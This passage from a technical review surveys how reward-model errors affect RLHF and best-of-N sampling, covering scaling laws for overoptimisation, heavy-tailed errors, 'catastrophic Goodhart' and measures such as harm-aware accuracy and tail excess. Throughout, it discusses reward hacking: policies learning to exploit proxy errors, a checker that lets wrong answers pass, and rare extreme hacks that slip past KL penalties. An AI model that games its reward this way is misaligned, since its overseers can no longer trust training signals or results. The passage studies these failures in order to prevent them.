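The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. Giving a common bad response a middling score can also do harm. If the two rewards in the example are swapped, the common response is really worth −1 but the proxy gives it 0.8. The proxy still ranks the best response first, so a policy that fully optimised it would have no regret. By time 20, however, the policy gives the overrated response 97% of the time, and its true return has fallen from −0.90 to −0.98.

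A reward error is usually benign if the misscored response scores below the policy's starting average. Scoring one of the bad responses −0.5 instead of −1 changes little, because the response loses probability either way. The exception is an error that puts the best response below the average.

Errors on very rare responses are also harmless at first, because the speed in the equation is proportional to the response's probability. The one-in-10,000 bad response that ruined the fully optimised policy in the section on test error would barely affect early training. But the paper's guarantee for rare responses weakens quickly, because the highest starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially with training time.

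The beneficial error is a low score for a common, mediocre response, as in the table. In practice, this bears on whether to give partial credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both instructions let it learn both in about half of the runs. In the rest it learned neither, because it produced too few fully correct responses to learn from.

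All of this theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network. The equation above also assumes that responses are unrelated, but training a language model on one response changes the probability of similar ones. The paper shows that if the mediocre response is similar enough to the best one, rewarding it can help the policy reach the best one. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay gets longer. A partly correct proof probably has a lot in common with a complete one, so it is hard to predict whether partial credit will help.

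The stall also depends on the algorithm. Natural policy gradient removes the factor $\pi(y)$ from the equation. Training on the true reward then takes 23 units to reach 90%, compared with 3 for the wrong proxy, so it is delayed but does not stall. Razin and colleagues note that this method is impractical for large language models because it has to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter.

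### Random errors and errors that grow

Errors that fall at random on right and wrong answers mostly slow training down. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified version of GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. In their model, accuracy rises towards 100% if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and falls towards zero if it accepts them less often. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones therefore leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one. Experiments on Python tasks with artificial noise reproduced this threshold.

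That result assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement checker broke this assumption because it looked only at the last two digits, and training led the model to wrong answers that always passed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that random errors at rates of up to 20% changed the results of code training by less than one percentage point on average, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

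*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty verifiers, describes an experiment in which completely random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on a newer test, and other model families gained little or got worse. Random rewards should teach a policy nothing, and researchers disagree about why accuracy rose. One explanation is that the algorithm amplified habits the model already had, and another is that the model had seen the test problems before.

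An error's effect can also change during a run. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict how editing a reward model will affect training. Early in training, the average of any quantity should change in proportion to its covariance with the edit's change to the score, measured over the current policy's responses to each prompt. They edited a proxy reward model to give more or less credit for features such as headers and lists, then applied this to the gap between the proxy and a "gold" reward from two stronger reward models.

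For six such edits, the forecast ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking after 20 to 30 steps. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77, so an engineer who relied on a 30-step trial would have ranked the edits badly. The late reversal also appeared with GRPO. Three genuine upgrades to the reward model kept their predicted order throughout, though three items would be in the right order by chance one time in six.

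*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar crossover between policies trained with two different judges, both of which reason before they score. The policy trained with the specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge was at 542.

### Harm-aware accuracy

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses its categories to adjust ranking accuracy. Harm-aware accuracy forgives a reward model for ranking the preferred response $y^+$ too low if every rejected response $y_k^-$ scores below the policy's average for that prompt, $\bar V(x)$. An item is correct if

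$$\max_k \hat R(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{\hat R(x,y^+),\; \bar V(x)\big\}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores the preferred response −0.3 and the rejected one −0.1. The measure counts this mistake if the policy's responses average −0.5, but ignores it if they average 0.2, because neither response should then gain probability. This is too lenient when the preferred response is the one the policy most needs to learn, because a score below the average lowers that response's probability.

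The researchers tested the measure on four language models and 13 reward models. They ran each combination three times and used ArmoRM as the stand-in for true reward. They also calculated the regret of choosing a reward model by its accuracy. Regret is the share of the best available improvement that the engineer gives up. For the larger Llama model, the best reward model raised true reward by 0.374 and the most accurate one raised it by 0.278, so the regret is 26%. The table gives rank correlations and regrets calculated from the paper's published averages.

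| Language model | Correlation: plain accuracy | Correlation: harm-aware | Regret: plain accuracy | Regret: harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly helped with the two Llama models, but it increased the regret for OLMo and made no difference for Qwen. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation needs to be about 0.56 to be statistically significant, and none of these correlations is that high. The regrets are even weaker evidence because they depend on only two reward models. Plain accuracy doesn't depend on the policy, so it selected the same reward model all four times, and harm-aware accuracy selected the other in three of the four cases.

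The effect of one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, depended heavily on the policy. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the largest improvement for OLMo and the smallest for the larger Llama model, and it made the other two policies much worse. After training with it, the smaller Llama model won only 0.9% of comparisons with its original version, according to a GPT judge. Harm-aware accuracy did not distinguish this reward model from another whose policy improved normally, since both scored 85.0%.

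The researchers measured these accuracies on prompts they also used for training. When they used RewardBench 2 instead, both kinds of accuracy predicted the results much less well.

### The conflict with reward distances

Distances such as STARC treat any change to the policy ordering as an error and ignore any change that preserves it. Neither rule matches what happens in training. For example, dividing every reward by ten leaves the STARC distance at zero, but policy gradient without a KL penalty then takes ten times as long. An engineer can often compensate with a higher learning rate. A harder problem for these distances is that errors of the same size can have opposite effects.

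The beneficial error and its harmful mirror image involve the same two reward functions with their roles swapped. The STARC distance between them, using L2 norms, is 0.82 either way. The worst-case regret is also the same, at 0.9 of the achievable range, and the regret between optimal policies is zero in both cases. The results of training are completely different:

| True reward of the common response | Proxy reward | True return at time 20, trained on true reward | True return at time 20, trained on proxy |
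|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.91 | −0.98 |

One argument for distances is that a worst-case guarantee is meant to hold for any optimiser. The STARC bound covers every pair of policies, regardless of how the engineer finds them or when training stops. The labels "benign" and "beneficial" apply only to a particular starting policy, algorithm and length of training. For example, the proxy that was so helpful in training becomes harmful when the engineer switches to best-of-4 with ties broken at random, where it gives a true return of 0.14, compared with 0.76 for the true reward.

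The reply is sound, but the guarantee is limited because it doesn't ensure that training will make any progress. Someone who publishes a reward model for others to use still needs to consider the worst case, since they can't know which policy or algorithm those users will choose. An engineer training a particular policy can get more specific information by scoring that policy's own responses. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring about 16 responses per prompt and recalculating at a later checkpoint, because the policy's responses will have changed.

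## Errors among the highest-scoring responses

A small sample of a policy's responses shows how a reward model scores typical ones, but best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring of N responses. The chance that this response comes from the top 1% of scores is $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 15% at N = 16, 47% at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256. A reward model that is wrong only in that top 1% can still have high ranking accuracy, but at N = 64 nearly half of the responses that users see come from that 1%.

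### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation moves a policy towards higher scores. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for ground truth and called its output the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by this model, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

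The gold reward rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-N formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at N = 19, for example, the gold reward returns to its starting value at about N = 8,100. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

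Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, which makes KL divergence a poor way to compare the two methods.

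*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the overoptimisation formula from reinforcement learning to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. When GPT-4's win rates were used as a stand-in for the true reward, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how the peak depends on the amount of data. They use a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, and prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most of order $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. The $\log M$ term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log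 2M}$ standard deviations above average. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to compute the gold reward, with values of N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. That difference is too small to distinguish the two, but the square root fit better for larger proxies. The practical advice is to let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a faster increase risks overoptimisation and a slower one wastes some of the data.

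These curves describe the fall in gold reward but don't explain it. Gao and colleagues noted that independent, normally distributed errors can't cause the fall, because the gold reward would keep rising with such errors.

### Best-of-N as a weighted average

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain when best-of-N gets worse by plotting true reward against score rank. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at quantile $u$ of the reward model's scores, where $u = 0.99$ marks the start of the top 1%. This is the calibration curve. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

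$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

Any of the $N$ responses can win, and a response at quantile $u$ wins if the other $N-1$ all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Only the ranks of the scores matter, so rescaling them changes nothing. Gui and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work, and add a result about drawing one more response:

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

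The new response changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. The factor $u^N(1-u)$ is the probability that the current winner is below quantile $u$ and the new response is above it. This factor is never negative, so adding a response can make best-of-N worse only if the calibration curve decreases somewhere.

Gui and colleagues also prove that $V$ can't have more turning points than $Q$. If the calibration curve rises to a single peak and then falls, an engineer can safely stop at the first N where another response brings no improvement. The average over many prompts may have several peaks even if the curve for each prompt has only one, in which case this stopping rule can fail.

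Suppose 50% of responses in the bottom 90% of scores are correct, 80% of those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, but only 20% of those in the top 1%.

| N | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 52% |
| 4 | 4% | 58% |
| 17 | 16% | 66% |
| 64 | 47% | 52% |
| 256 | 92% | 25% |

Picking the response that the reward model scores highest out of N works best at N = 17. At N = 64, it does slightly worse than picking a response at random, even though 99% of the model's scores fall in a range where higher-scoring responses are, on average, at least as good as lower-scoring ones.

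### Three kinds of error tail

Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward has an upper limit. A very high score can then result from a good response or a large error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

In the next table, half of all responses are correct and have a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. Each entry is the chance that a response with a given score is correct. The Gaussian errors have a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace errors have a scale of 1, and the heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

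| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 73% | 51% |

An incorrect response needs an error one unit larger than a correct response does to get the same score. If errors are Gaussian, each extra unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before, so a response with an extreme score almost certainly has a high true reward. Best-of-N keeps improving, though slowly. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, each extra unit reduces the probability by the same factor, and best-of-N levels off. If errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of a response's quality, and best-of-N eventually returns to the average true reward of a random response, which Gui and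 colleagues call the prior mean. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, the best N is 11.

Even if only a tiny share of the errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian, the result is eventually the same, because the heavy-tailed errors account for nearly all of the most extreme scores. A smaller share delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

### Why a KL penalty may not protect

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty in RLHF. Suppose the reference policy's responses score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ above 1, so that one in a million scores above 100. A policy that raises this probability to 1%, and otherwise behaves as before, increases the average score by about 1.5 points at a KL divergence of 0.08 from the reference policy. If it instead raises the probability of a score above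 10,000 from one in a trillion to 0.01%, it gains the same 1.5 points at a KL divergence of only 0.002.

When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score by any amount while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. If true reward has a light tail, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, a policy that close to the reference has almost the same true reward. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for a huge proxy reward with no gain in true reward. The heavy tail also means that the exact solution to the RLHF objective no longer exists, because the factor $e^{\hat R/\beta}$ has an infinite average and the objective has no maximum.

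The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence grow together, which may allow true reward to rise. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to keep KL divergence near a target. Once the proxy reward is very large, the policy can gain more by making its rare hacks more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

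Limiting the range of the proxy reward prevents the problem but can introduce another error. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one. The chi-squared penalty from the section on safe optimisation also behaves differently from KL here. The square root of the chi-squared divergence is about 10 and 100 for the two policies above, so the more extreme hack is penalised more.

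Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for random token strings were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

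### When the size of the error depends on quality

Gao and colleagues found that true reward fell, which light-tailed errors shouldn't cause if they are independent of true reward. Their reward models may have had errors with heavier tails than those of the open models, but Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors weren't independent of true reward.

Gui and colleagues show how much damage this can do even when every error is Gaussian. Suppose correct and incorrect responses are equally common. Scores for correct responses have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The reward model ranks a correct response above an incorrect one 67% of the time. Two-thirds of the responses that score 2 are correct, but only 1.5% of those that score 5 are, because 5 is four standard deviations above the mean for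 correct responses and two and a half above the mean for incorrect ones.

If the errors are Gaussian and their spread is largest at one level of true reward, the highest scores come almost entirely from responses at that level. If that level is below average, best-of-N does worse than choosing at random when N is large, which errors independent of true reward can't cause. A reward model that is consistent on good answers but erratic on bad ones would have this problem.

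Gao and colleagues blamed the decline mainly on responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Such errors are largest in the responses that optimisation selects.

### Tail excess and a cap on N

The theory suggests measuring the top of the calibration curve directly. Gui and colleagues define the tail excess as the average true reward of the top-scoring responses minus the average for all responses:

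$$\mathcal{T}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \big(Q(u) - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)\, du.$$

With $\tau = 0.99$, this covers the top 1%. A negative value means the responses the reward model scores highest are worse than random ones. Computing it requires a pool of responses with known true reward, such as maths answers that a program can check.

The tail excess depends on the choice of $\tau$. In the example where best-of-17 was optimal, it is −32 percentage points for the top 1% of responses but +17 for the top eighth, because the good responses between the 90th and 99th percentiles outweigh the bad ones above them. A wide band can therefore hide errors in a narrower band within it, but estimates from a narrow band are noisy because it contains few responses.

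To turn the measure into a cap on N, Gui and colleagues split the prompts into two halves. If the tail excess is negative on the first half, they find the N that gives the most correct answers there and use it as the cap. Otherwise they keep the largest N available. They then measure the effect of the cap on the second half and repeat the process with the halves swapped. Choosing and testing the cap on the same prompts would exaggerate its benefit.

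### What the tests found

The first test used 162 synthetic settings, combining three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and true reward, with N up to 512. In the 54 settings with uniformly distributed true rewards, best-of-N performance eventually declined as N grew in all 24 with the heaviest error tails, but never with Gaussian or Laplace errors. A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. With the heaviest tail, the best N rose from 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to 32 at 0.95.

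The mildest heavy tail produced no decline up to N = 512, although the theory guarantees one at some larger N. In 12 further settings, the spread of the errors depended on true reward. The worst responses had the widest errors in six of these, and best-of-N performance declined in four of the six, including one with 83% ranking accuracy. These tests confirm the theory in settings built to match it, but they don't measure how common such errors are in practice.

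In a more realistic test, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and varied what the reward model could read. The table gives results for a reward model from the Tulu 3 family. Tail excess is measured on the top 1%, and the last column shows the fall in the share of correct answers from the best N to N = 256, with a 95% interval. Both are in percentage points.

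| Input to the reward model | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Fall by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Question hidden by a placeholder | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

Of the 16 original conditions (four reward models, two sets of maths problems, with and without the question), only one showed a clear decline, and in it the reward model saw only the answer. The missing question can't be the whole reason, because the model still performed adequately when a placeholder replaced the question. The answer-only format also put the answer where the user's message normally goes, and this change of role may have disrupted the model's scoring.

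The largest test with real reward models reused the responses from Preference Proxy Evaluations, with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 responses per prompt. Six of the 65 model-task combinations had a negative tail excess for the top four responses, all six on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. One of these six reward models improved the results at N = 2 and then lost 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others did clearly worse than random selection, by 8 to 17 points at N = 32.

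Failures were therefore rare. The results aren't independent evidence that code is especially prone to them, because Frick and colleagues had already noticed the decline on programming problems in the same data. The incorrect programs with top scores tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to be valid Python. The risk also depended on which language model wrote the code. One reward model had a tail excess of +13 points on programs by a Llama model and −13 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

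Capping N raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.9 points across all 65. A softer rule, which picks a response at random but favours higher-ranked ones, raised it by 9.2 and 0.7 points, so the cap had no clear advantage.

Tail excess didn't clearly beat ranking accuracy as a warning sign either. Each of the 65 combinations gave two held-out tests, and a cap reliably helped in nine of the 130. When one test where the cap helped was paired with one where it didn't, comparing tail excess identified the test where it helped 98.3% of the time, and comparing ranking accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. All six failing reward models had a ranking accuracy between 39% and 54% on the programming task, so an ordinary accuracy test on that task would have identified them. Eight of the nine successful caps were also on that task,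 so there is little evidence about failures on other tasks.

In principle, tail excess can detect faults that accuracy misses, though these data contained no clear case of a reward model with high accuracy and a bad tail. An engineer can also use the calibration curve to help choose N. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without labels, was a poor predictor.

### Two related measures

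Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had proposed a similar measure, RETA, in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*. RETA divides the average quality of the fraction of responses that the reward model scores highest by the average quality of all responses to the same prompt, so a value of 1 means the model selects no better than chance. They used GPT-4 to rate 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, for about $200, and researchers can reuse those ratings to evaluate any new reward model.

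Chen and colleagues argue that the usual best-of-N curve is unstable because it depends on a single response. In their data, choosing the second-best response instead of the best noticeably changed how the reward models compared. Averaging over the top quarter of responses gives steadier results but is not very informative about N = 64, where almost half of the selected responses come from the top 1%.

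Chen and colleagues also conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to reliability. The reward model with the highest accuracy on the original test set, 83%, was among the three worst by RETA. Across their ten reward models, the published scores give a rank correlation of only 0.12 between that accuracy and RETA for the top quarter of responses. But when they measured accuracy on pairs of the same responses that RETA uses, again with GPT-4 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.90. This agrees with Gui and colleagues, who found that accuracy works well if the test uses the right responses. Chen and colleagues left the link between RETA and the results of RLHF to later work.

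A different problem arises when the judge's scores vary from one call to the next, as a language model's often do. The winner's score is then partly luck. If 16 responses are equally good and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 1.8 points too high on average. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) avoids this bias by scoring each response several times, choosing the winner with all but one of the scores, and evaluating it with the remaining score. This is repeated with each score held out in turn, and the results are averaged.

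Shah and Li prove that a fixed table with $K$ scores per response allows an unbiased estimate only for selection rules that use fewer than $K$ of them. With eight scores per response, an engineer can evaluate a rule that averages seven without bias, but a rule that averages all eight requires a fresh score for the winner. When the rule uses $K-1$ scores and the noise is normal, the unbiased estimate's worst-case squared error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is slower than the $1/K$ rate of the best biased method. Shah and Li tested the method only on synthetic scores. It also estimates the judge's average score, not true reward, so a judge that consistently overrates confident answers will overrate a confident winner again on the held-out call.

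### What a finite sample cannot show

Even with perfect labels, a pool of responses can't establish that a larger N is safe. Gui and colleagues prove that if two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores, the true reward of best-of-N differs by at most

$$\big(r_{\max} - r_{\min}\big)\big(1 - (1-\delta)^N\big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest true rewards. A fault as rare as the one-in-10,000 bad response in the section on test error can change the result by at most 0.3% of the range at N = 32, although it would affect most selections at N = 10,000. For any curve measured up to some N, there is therefore another that is almost identical up to that point and later returns to the average of random selection.

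Pooling prompts only partly solves this. Each task in the 65-combination test had about 16,000 responses. Such a fault would affect one or two of them, too few to tell from ordinary mistakes. Gui and colleagues advise engineers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of responses per prompt. They suggest plotting how quickly high scores become rarer among incorrect responses, to identify which kind of error tail a reward model has. That plot has the same limitation, because a small share of heavy-tailed errors may not appear in the sample.
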